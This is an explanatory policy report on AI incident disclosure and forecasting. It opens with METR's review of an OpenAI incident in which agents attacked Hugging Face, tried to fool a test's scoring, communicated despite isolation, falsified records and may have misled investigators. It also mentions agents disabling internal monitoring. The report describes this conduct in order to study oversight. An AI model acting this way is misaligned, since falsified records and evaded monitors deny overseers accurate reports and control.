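METR's findings corrected an important part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its models broke in to obtain the answers to the test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. It also found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol for about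 5%.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined, and it saw no sign of larger changes. Developers still rely on such records when they write incident reports, so an honest company could publish a false account because its own models had falsified the records.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and a later stage in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded how well its safeguards had worked and how it had responded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

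The researchers could not read all the records themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest that affects any reviewer who needs an invitation. It wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgement calls about drafting and redactions. It still stands by its conclusions.

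### What California alleges

On 4 August a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices.

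California alleges that OpenAI knowingly built and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and made deceptive public promises about safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. The state also argues that outsiders don't know the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been open about them.

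OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, and that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). No court has yet ruled on the claims. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to demand internal documents from May and June, which could answer Calvin's question.

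### How a true report can mislead

A report can be accurate in every sentence and still leave readers with the wrong idea. Much depends on which tests a developer chooses and how it counts the results. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. If it gets ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

A developer could truthfully report either figure, but the second is the one that matters to a criminal who can keep trying. Scores also depend on the tools that testers give a model. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.6's score for speeding up code both with and without experimental tools, but a system card with only the lower score would have been equally true.

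Vague thresholds let a company choose its conclusion after seeing the results. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A company can keep such a promise by briefly considering a pause and deciding against it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that even a firmer commitment can depend on how the company interprets it.

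Delay can also make an accurate report misleading. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that its review "to date" had found no other activity as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. It did not say how much of the review was complete. The words "to date" kept the statement true whatever the company found later, but a hurried reader could easily have concluded that nothing else as serious had happened.

Companies usually have lawyers check sensitive announcements, and the approved wording may claim less than it seems to. OpenAI's original announcement said, truthfully, that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but the team did so three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. The announcement also called the more capable of the models "pre-release", which suggests a product on its way to customers. A week later OpenAI explained that the model was a research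 prototype it had never intended to release. Outsiders do not know who chose these words or why, and some of the wording may have been careless because it was written in the first days of an emergency.

Readers can partly protect themselves by looking for dates, the number of attempts behind a test score, and results that appeared in the previous report but not in the new one.

### Does legal liability make companies more candid?

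A company that faces penalties for false statements has to check what it says. Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold in a securities filing before it updated its own policy page. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework. California's lawsuit could extend the principle by requiring companies to be able to support their general promises about safety.

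Regular reports help because they make changes visible. If a developer publishes the same figure three times and then omits it, readers will ask why. The Midas Project could spot the missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had published the list of categories in advance.

Liability can also discourage disclosure. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable its monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company might reasonably respond by advising their own company to publish less.

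Whether the law encourages candour depends on how the penalty for hiding an incident compares with the cost of reporting it. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering it anyway. If they do, the developer loses the same $50 million and also pays a penalty, *P*, for hiding it. A company that cares only about money will report the incident if

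0.3 × ($50 million + *P*) > $50 million

so *P* must be more than about $117 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in within an hour. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be enough for a company of that size.

Better detection would also help. If outsiders had a 90% chance of discovering the incident, a penalty of about $6 million would be enough. Protecting companies that report promptly would reduce the $50 million, but could make it harder for people harmed by the incident to get compensation.

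### Clinical trials

Researchers have had longer to measure how well companies obey other reporting laws. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data. Sponsors must also register each trial near its start, so outsiders can see which results are overdue.

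Compliance was poor at first. Anderson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 that sponsors had posted results within a year for 13% of 13,327 trials, and at any time for 38%. Clearer rules took effect in 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had met the deadline for 41% of 4,209 trials and had posted results for 64%. Companies did better than universities, perhaps because they have staff to deal with regulators.

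The Food and Drug Administration could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it had fined nobody by April 2021, when it issued its first formal notice of non-compliance. It had sent only a few dozen warning letters by then, though most recipients soon posted the missing results. Research funders were no stricter. In 2022 the health department's inspector general examined 72 trials that the National Institutes of Health had funded or run and found that 37 had late or missing results. The institutes had kept funding researchers who had not reported their results.

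When sponsors did post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the website's fixed format seems to have made them more candid. In a 2014 study, Hartung and colleagues compared 110 trials on the website with the journal articles about them. The two sources gave different numbers of patients with serious adverse events, such as side effects that put them in hospital, for 38 trials, and the website gave the higher number for 33 of those. Researchers could choose what to emphasise in an article, but the website's format called for the same figures from everyone.

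### Toxic releases

After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the United States began requiring factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each named factory in the Toxics Release Inventory.

Early estimates suggested that about a third of the factories covered by the law had failed to report. Brehm and Hamilton studied factories in Minnesota in 1996 and concluded that ignorance of the law explained this better than deliberate evasion. If so, telling factories about the duty may have increased reporting more than heavier fines.

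Publicity strongly affected the companies that reported. Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industry. Total reported releases fell by almost half in about ten years.

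Some of that fall may not have been real. The law lets factories estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In 2006, De Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the government's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match a fall in measured pollution. For lead and nitric acid, the reported figures had an unusual pattern of first digits, which suggested that some factories had not calculated them properly.

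### Where the comparison breaks down

Both examples suggest that compliance with an AI reporting law will be patchy in its early years, and that even modest enforcement would improve it. AI developers have less excuse for not complying than small factories do, since the law covers only a few large companies with plenty of lawyers. A regulator could also check every one of them, which would be impossible with thousands of trials.

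Outsiders could calculate compliance rates for clinical trials only because they had a list of the results that sponsors were required to report. The public has no such list of unreleased AI models or of the tests that developers have run on them. If a developer runs 30 tests and publishes the results of 20, outsiders can't tell that ten are missing. Notifications under the EU's AI Act give officials part of such a list, but it stays confidential.

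Toxic releases are also easier to check than an AI model's abilities, because scientists can put an air monitor outside a factory fence but cannot test a model that never leaves a company's computers. Information about AI models can go out of date sooner too. A trial result that arrives a year late can still help patients, whereas a developer may have replaced an AI model several times in that period.

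### What outside reviewers can and cannot fix

Outside review works best on errors that show up in the evidence. METR's reviewers found that Anthropic had miscounted an answer in its staff survey, and they corrected the stated motive for the Hugging Face attack. A reviewer can also tell readers when a company's conclusion is stronger than its evidence, or when a redaction hides something important. METR's report on Hugging Face says that, apart from the cases it mentions, OpenAI had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. This lets readers judge what they are missing without seeing the redacted material.

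Reviewers have much more trouble with evidence they aren't given. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR told OpenAI that the first set of records it received was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the researchers back and supplied more. A less cooperative company could have refused. Even when a company supplies every record, a small team can't read them all. If a dangerous behaviour appears in one record in 1,000, a random sample of 1,300 records will miss it about 27% of the time.

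METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This access would help researchers explain why a model misbehaved as well as what it did. It would also expose more of a company's most valuable secrets, so companies are unlikely to offer it to everyone who asks.

If audits were mandatory, auditors would not need an invitation from the developer. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

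An auditor with legal powers could check whether a developer had run the tests it promised, reported all the results and told officials about incidents on time. Those are mostly questions of fact. The auditor could not settle every argument about what the results mean, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over its threshold showed. A yearly audit would also give little warning. If an auditor visits in January and a model crosses a threshold in March, the auditor might not find out for ten months.

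## Can disclosure, expert panels and markets be combined?

Disclosure, expert panels and markets each have weaknesses that the others might offset. By December 2026, nobody had fully implemented any of the five designs below, although parts of each exist.

| Design | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Scored mandatory forecasts | Signatories of the EU Code estimate when their models will pass the next risk tier | Publishing and scoring those estimates |
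| Sealed forecasts | Anthropic seals descriptions of software flaws | Sealing developers' forecasts of what their models will do |
| Confidential panel across developers | Staff surveys at single companies, and a METR study of several | A regular joint forecast |
| Outside forecasters with confidential access | OpenAI's exercise before GPT-4, and METR's reviews | Regular public probabilities from people with access |
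| Subsidised markets closed to insiders | Subsidies, and employer checks on some contracts | Markets on facts that AI laws will make public |

### Forecasts that developers must stand by

Companies that have signed the EU's *Code of Practice* already owe the AI Office timeline estimates. They must also log every change to their safety frameworks with a date and an explanation, so officials should be able to find the old estimates. A scoring scheme would add four steps:

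1. Every six months, each developer states the probability that it will pass each tier within 6, 12 and 24 months.
2. The AI Office stores these forecasts. The developer can add new ones but cannot replace old ones.
3. An outside reviewer decides whether the developer has passed the tier.
4. After a fixed delay, such as a year, the AI Office publishes the forecasts and their Brier scores.

There is a precedent for the delay in the US Federal Reserve, which publishes its staff's economic forecasts after about five years so that outsiders can check them. AI would need a much shorter delay. In 2000 the economists Christina Romer and David Romer reported that the staff had forecast inflation much better than commercial forecasters, although later studies found a smaller advantage.

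Exposing a dishonest developer takes many forecasts. Suppose a developer says 20% whenever it really believes 50%, and its private beliefs are accurate. After five such forecasts, perhaps three of the events have happened. That is weak evidence of dishonesty, because an honest forecaster who said 20% would see three or more about 6% of the time. After 20 forecasts, about ten events should have happened, and an honest forecaster would see ten or more only about 0.3% of the time. Officials could then treat the developer's next "20%" as closer to 50%.

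These figures assume that the events are independent, but one breakthrough could move a model past several tiers at once. Developers should therefore also forecast events that happen more often. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) suggests release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

A developer can also improve its score by influencing the outcome. If it forecast a 10% chance of passing a tier this year, it can postpone the decisive test until January. The reviewer should therefore choose the test date.

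### Sealed forecasts

A developer can keep a forecast private for now and still prove later that it made it. It adds a long random string to the file containing the forecast, then runs the file through a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short code called a hash. The developer publishes the hash immediately and the file later. Anyone can then run the file through the same function and check that the result matches the published hash. This method, called a cryptographic commitment, works because nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find a different file with the same hash.

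The random string is necessary because forecasts are short. If the file contained only a whole-number percentage, a rival could hash all 101 possible values in an instant and see which one matched.

Anthropic already uses commitments for software flaws that its models have found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of reports on unrepaired flaws and promised to reveal each report within 135 days of alerting those responsible for the software. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 hashes (Anthropic, 2026).

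A hash proves only that a file exists, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the file could be empty. The dates in the ledger can also be doubtful, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared in the ledger. A forecast dated before the event but posted after it would be worthless, so an outside body should receive each hash and record the date.

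The greatest danger is that a developer will open only the sealed forecasts that came true. Suppose it has no idea in which of the next eight quarters its model will cross a threshold. It could seal eight files, each naming a different quarter, and later open only the right one, so that readers would see a perfect forecast that had taken no skill.

To prevent this, the outside body could publish the list of questions and accept one sealed forecast per question in each period. The developer would have to unseal every forecast by a fixed date, and any forecast it kept sealed would get the worst possible Brier score, 1. Anthropic's ledger has part of this protection, because withdrawn entries stay on the list and readers can count them.

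Sealing a forecast takes almost no money or effort, but the forecast can't serve as a warning until someone opens the file, so officials would need a readable copy from the start.

### A confidential panel across developers

An independent body could ask staff at several developers the same question in confidence and publish only a combined estimate. Developers would first release participants from their confidentiality agreements for this purpose. The body would then question perhaps 20 people at each company, using a single definition of automated research, and calculate each company's median answer. This is only a proposal, but the EU Code lets developers base their timeline estimates on joint surveys, so signatories could start one without a new law.

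A combined figure can still expose one company. Suppose the medians at five developers are 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 70%, and the body publishes the average, 26%. Next quarter the fifth developer leaves, the other four give the same answers, and the average falls to 15%. Anyone can now calculate the missing answer:

5 × 26% − 4 × 15% = 70%

The participants can work out even more, because each knows its own answer. If only two developers took part, each could calculate the other's answer exactly.

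Rounding both averages to the nearest ten, to 30% and 20%, would help, because the same calculation would then show only that the fifth developer's answer was at least 25%. A fixed membership would help too. Under guidance they withdrew in 2023, US antitrust agencies approved surveys of prices and wages among healthcare providers if an outside body ran them, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers took part, and none contributed more than a quarter of any figure. The 26% average would fail the last condition, because more than half of it comes from one developer.

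The average is also a poor guide to danger, since one company is enough to automate AI research. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one developer succeeds is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 84%

If the same breakthroughs would help all five, the chance could be as low as 70%. In either case, the average of 26% would badly mislead the public.

### Outside forecasters with confidential access

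OpenAI tried a version of this before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the company recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release might affect "acceleration risk". This is the danger that companies would race one another, lower their safety standards and bring forward more powerful AI. The forecasters predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce this risk, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

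OpenAI called its approach "still experimental". In the GPT-4 system card, it gave no probabilities and did not say whether the forecasts had changed its plans. Nobody can score the forecasts either, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had delayed the release by another six months.

A better design would ask about events whose outcomes people can later check. An independent body would choose perhaps five forecasters based on their track records. After promising confidentiality and agreeing not to trade on what they learned, these forecasters would read the developer's test results and training plans and publish only a probability. On the same day, equally skilled forecasters without access would answer the same question. Over many questions, the difference between the two groups' Brier scores would show how much the secret evidence improved the forecasts.

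METR's reviewers have already had this kind of access, though they used it to check Anthropic's reasoning, not to make regular forecasts. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave them a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. *Model access for third parties*, an online forum post, proposes letting outsiders, including AI capability forecasters, use the same models as a developer's staff. It suggests that access for just three to five organisations might bring most of the benefit.

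Such work is slow, and access usually requires an invitation. It also takes good forecasters out of public contests, like the participant who skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score.

Abaluck proposes replacing most of these people with AI systems. The systems would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes, and would estimate the chance of specific disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator would leave the secure computers running the systems. Several different models would make the forecasts, and developers would not know which ones, to make it harder for a developer's own AI to collude with the forecasting models.

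Cryptographically secure environments could let outsiders test a model without exposing a company's secrets, but the technology is at an early stage. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe a Google DeepMind trial of tests in such environments in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

Abaluck wants development to pause if the forecast probability of disaster is high enough. That would make the forecasts hard to score, because if a developer paused and no disaster followed, nobody could tell whether the pause had prevented one or the forecast had been wrong. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide evidence, so Abaluck proposes heavy fines, loss of permission to train models and, in some cases, criminal charges. He admits that it may be impossible to stop AI models from hiding code on their own initiative.

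### Markets on facts that the law will make public

The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* suggests subsidising important markets on AI, partly because insiders would reveal what they know by trading. A legally safer design would bar insiders from trading and use mandatory reports to obtain their private information.

The sponsor would first find a fact that a developer or regulator must publish by a known date, then quote the legal duty to publish it in the contract and pay for a market maker. The exchange would bar anyone who works for the developers, their auditors or the regulator from trading, and would settle the contract using the official record. This would avoid relying on a single company's voluntary disclosures, one weakness that *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* identifies.

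California's yearly totals of AI safety incidents, which begin in 2027, would be a suitable subject, and federal measures may provide more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. It also describes three proposed federal laws that would set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Another bill would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Those reports could settle a market only if officials published them.

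Hanson's market maker would cap the sponsor's losses. The main weakness is that, if the ban keeps insiders from trading, prices will reflect only public knowledge. Officials who have a developer's confidential forecast could still usefully compare it with the market price. If the forecast is 70% and the price is 20%, the public is unprepared, and officials have a reason to publish more.

### When an official report is false

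A false report from a developer would undermine most of these designs, and often only an employee could expose it. Employees who speak out can lose a lot of money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* group, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

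The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Government employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that protection for private employees generally covers only particular kinds of wrongdoing. An engineer who warns the government about a dangerous but legal AI model may therefore have no federal protection.

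California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects warnings about catastrophic risks and reports that a developer has broken the law, for example by making a materially false statement about such a risk. But lawmakers narrowed who is protected shortly before passing it, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final version covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who found a hidden test result would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but does little for warnings about dangers that break no law.

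The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI companies' employees. In June 2026 two senators proposed nearly identical rules, which would also protect contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the *Code of Practice*'s safety chapter found existing protections too limited and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. The office opened one in November 2025.

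Dishonest forecasts are harder to expose than false test results. If a developer tells officials that the chance of an event is 20%, an employee who believes it is 60% cannot show that anyone lied. A planning document that uses 60% would be much stronger evidence. A law that requires forecasts should therefore also require developers to hand over the estimates they use internally. An employee could then report a missing or altered document.

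### The designs applied to automated research

Anthropic has already declared that it has met its threshold for automated AI research, so suppose the question is whether Google DeepMind will have, by 30 June 2028, a model that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. The question quotes the company's current wording and names an outside reviewer to apply it.

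In January 2027, Google DeepMind gives the AI Office a forecast of 35% and publishes a hash of it. Outside forecasters who have read the company's test results publish an estimate of 55%, while those without access estimate 25%. A market cannot settle a question about a secret model, so traders bet instead on whether the company will publicly announce by the same date that it has reached this level, and the price is 15 cents.

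The confidential evidence accounts for 30 points of the 40-point gap between the informed forecasters and the market. The other 10 probably reflect the chance that the company reaches the level without announcing it in time. The AI Office can also ask why the company's own forecast is 20 points below that of outsiders who have seen its evidence. The panel of staff from several developers estimates the chance that any of those developers will reach the level, which matters more to the public than which company is first.

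If the reviewer rules "yes" in July 2028, the Brier scores will be 0.42 for Google DeepMind, 0.20 for the forecasters with access and 0.56 for those without. A single score is weak evidence of a group's accuracy, but it would be the first entry in each group's record.

### Could early warning do harm?

A published estimate that one company is close to automating research could make its rivals hurry and neglect safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can move faster by taking less care. In their model, the danger grew as teams learned more about their own and one another's abilities. But the model leaves out governments and the public, who could use such an estimate to slow the race or prepare for its results.

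Rivals also learn about one another by hiring each other's staff and testing each other's products. OpenAI found that keeping a launch quiet does little to prevent acceleration when people can easily try the new abilities. The public would therefore probably learn more from an early estimate than competitors would. If the estimate gave a government six months' extra notice but brought the dangerous model forward by one month, the government would still gain five months. Nobody has measured either effect, and the government would lose time if the model came forward by more than six months.

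Of these designs, a probability for a named company is the most likely to provoke its rivals, who would learn nothing from a sealed forecast. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* warns that people may also change their behaviour if they expect a leak. For example, managers might stop writing down their estimates.

Some answers are dangerous to disclose. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. They are moving their own systems by mid-2027 to newer cryptography that does not share the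 weaknesses.

A public market on whether AI would break a particular form of encryption could have shown attackers where to look months earlier. Forecasts about specific weapons or security flaws should therefore go to officials first, in confidence. The case for publishing forecasts about automated research is stronger, because knowing that the probability is 55% does not help anyone automate it.
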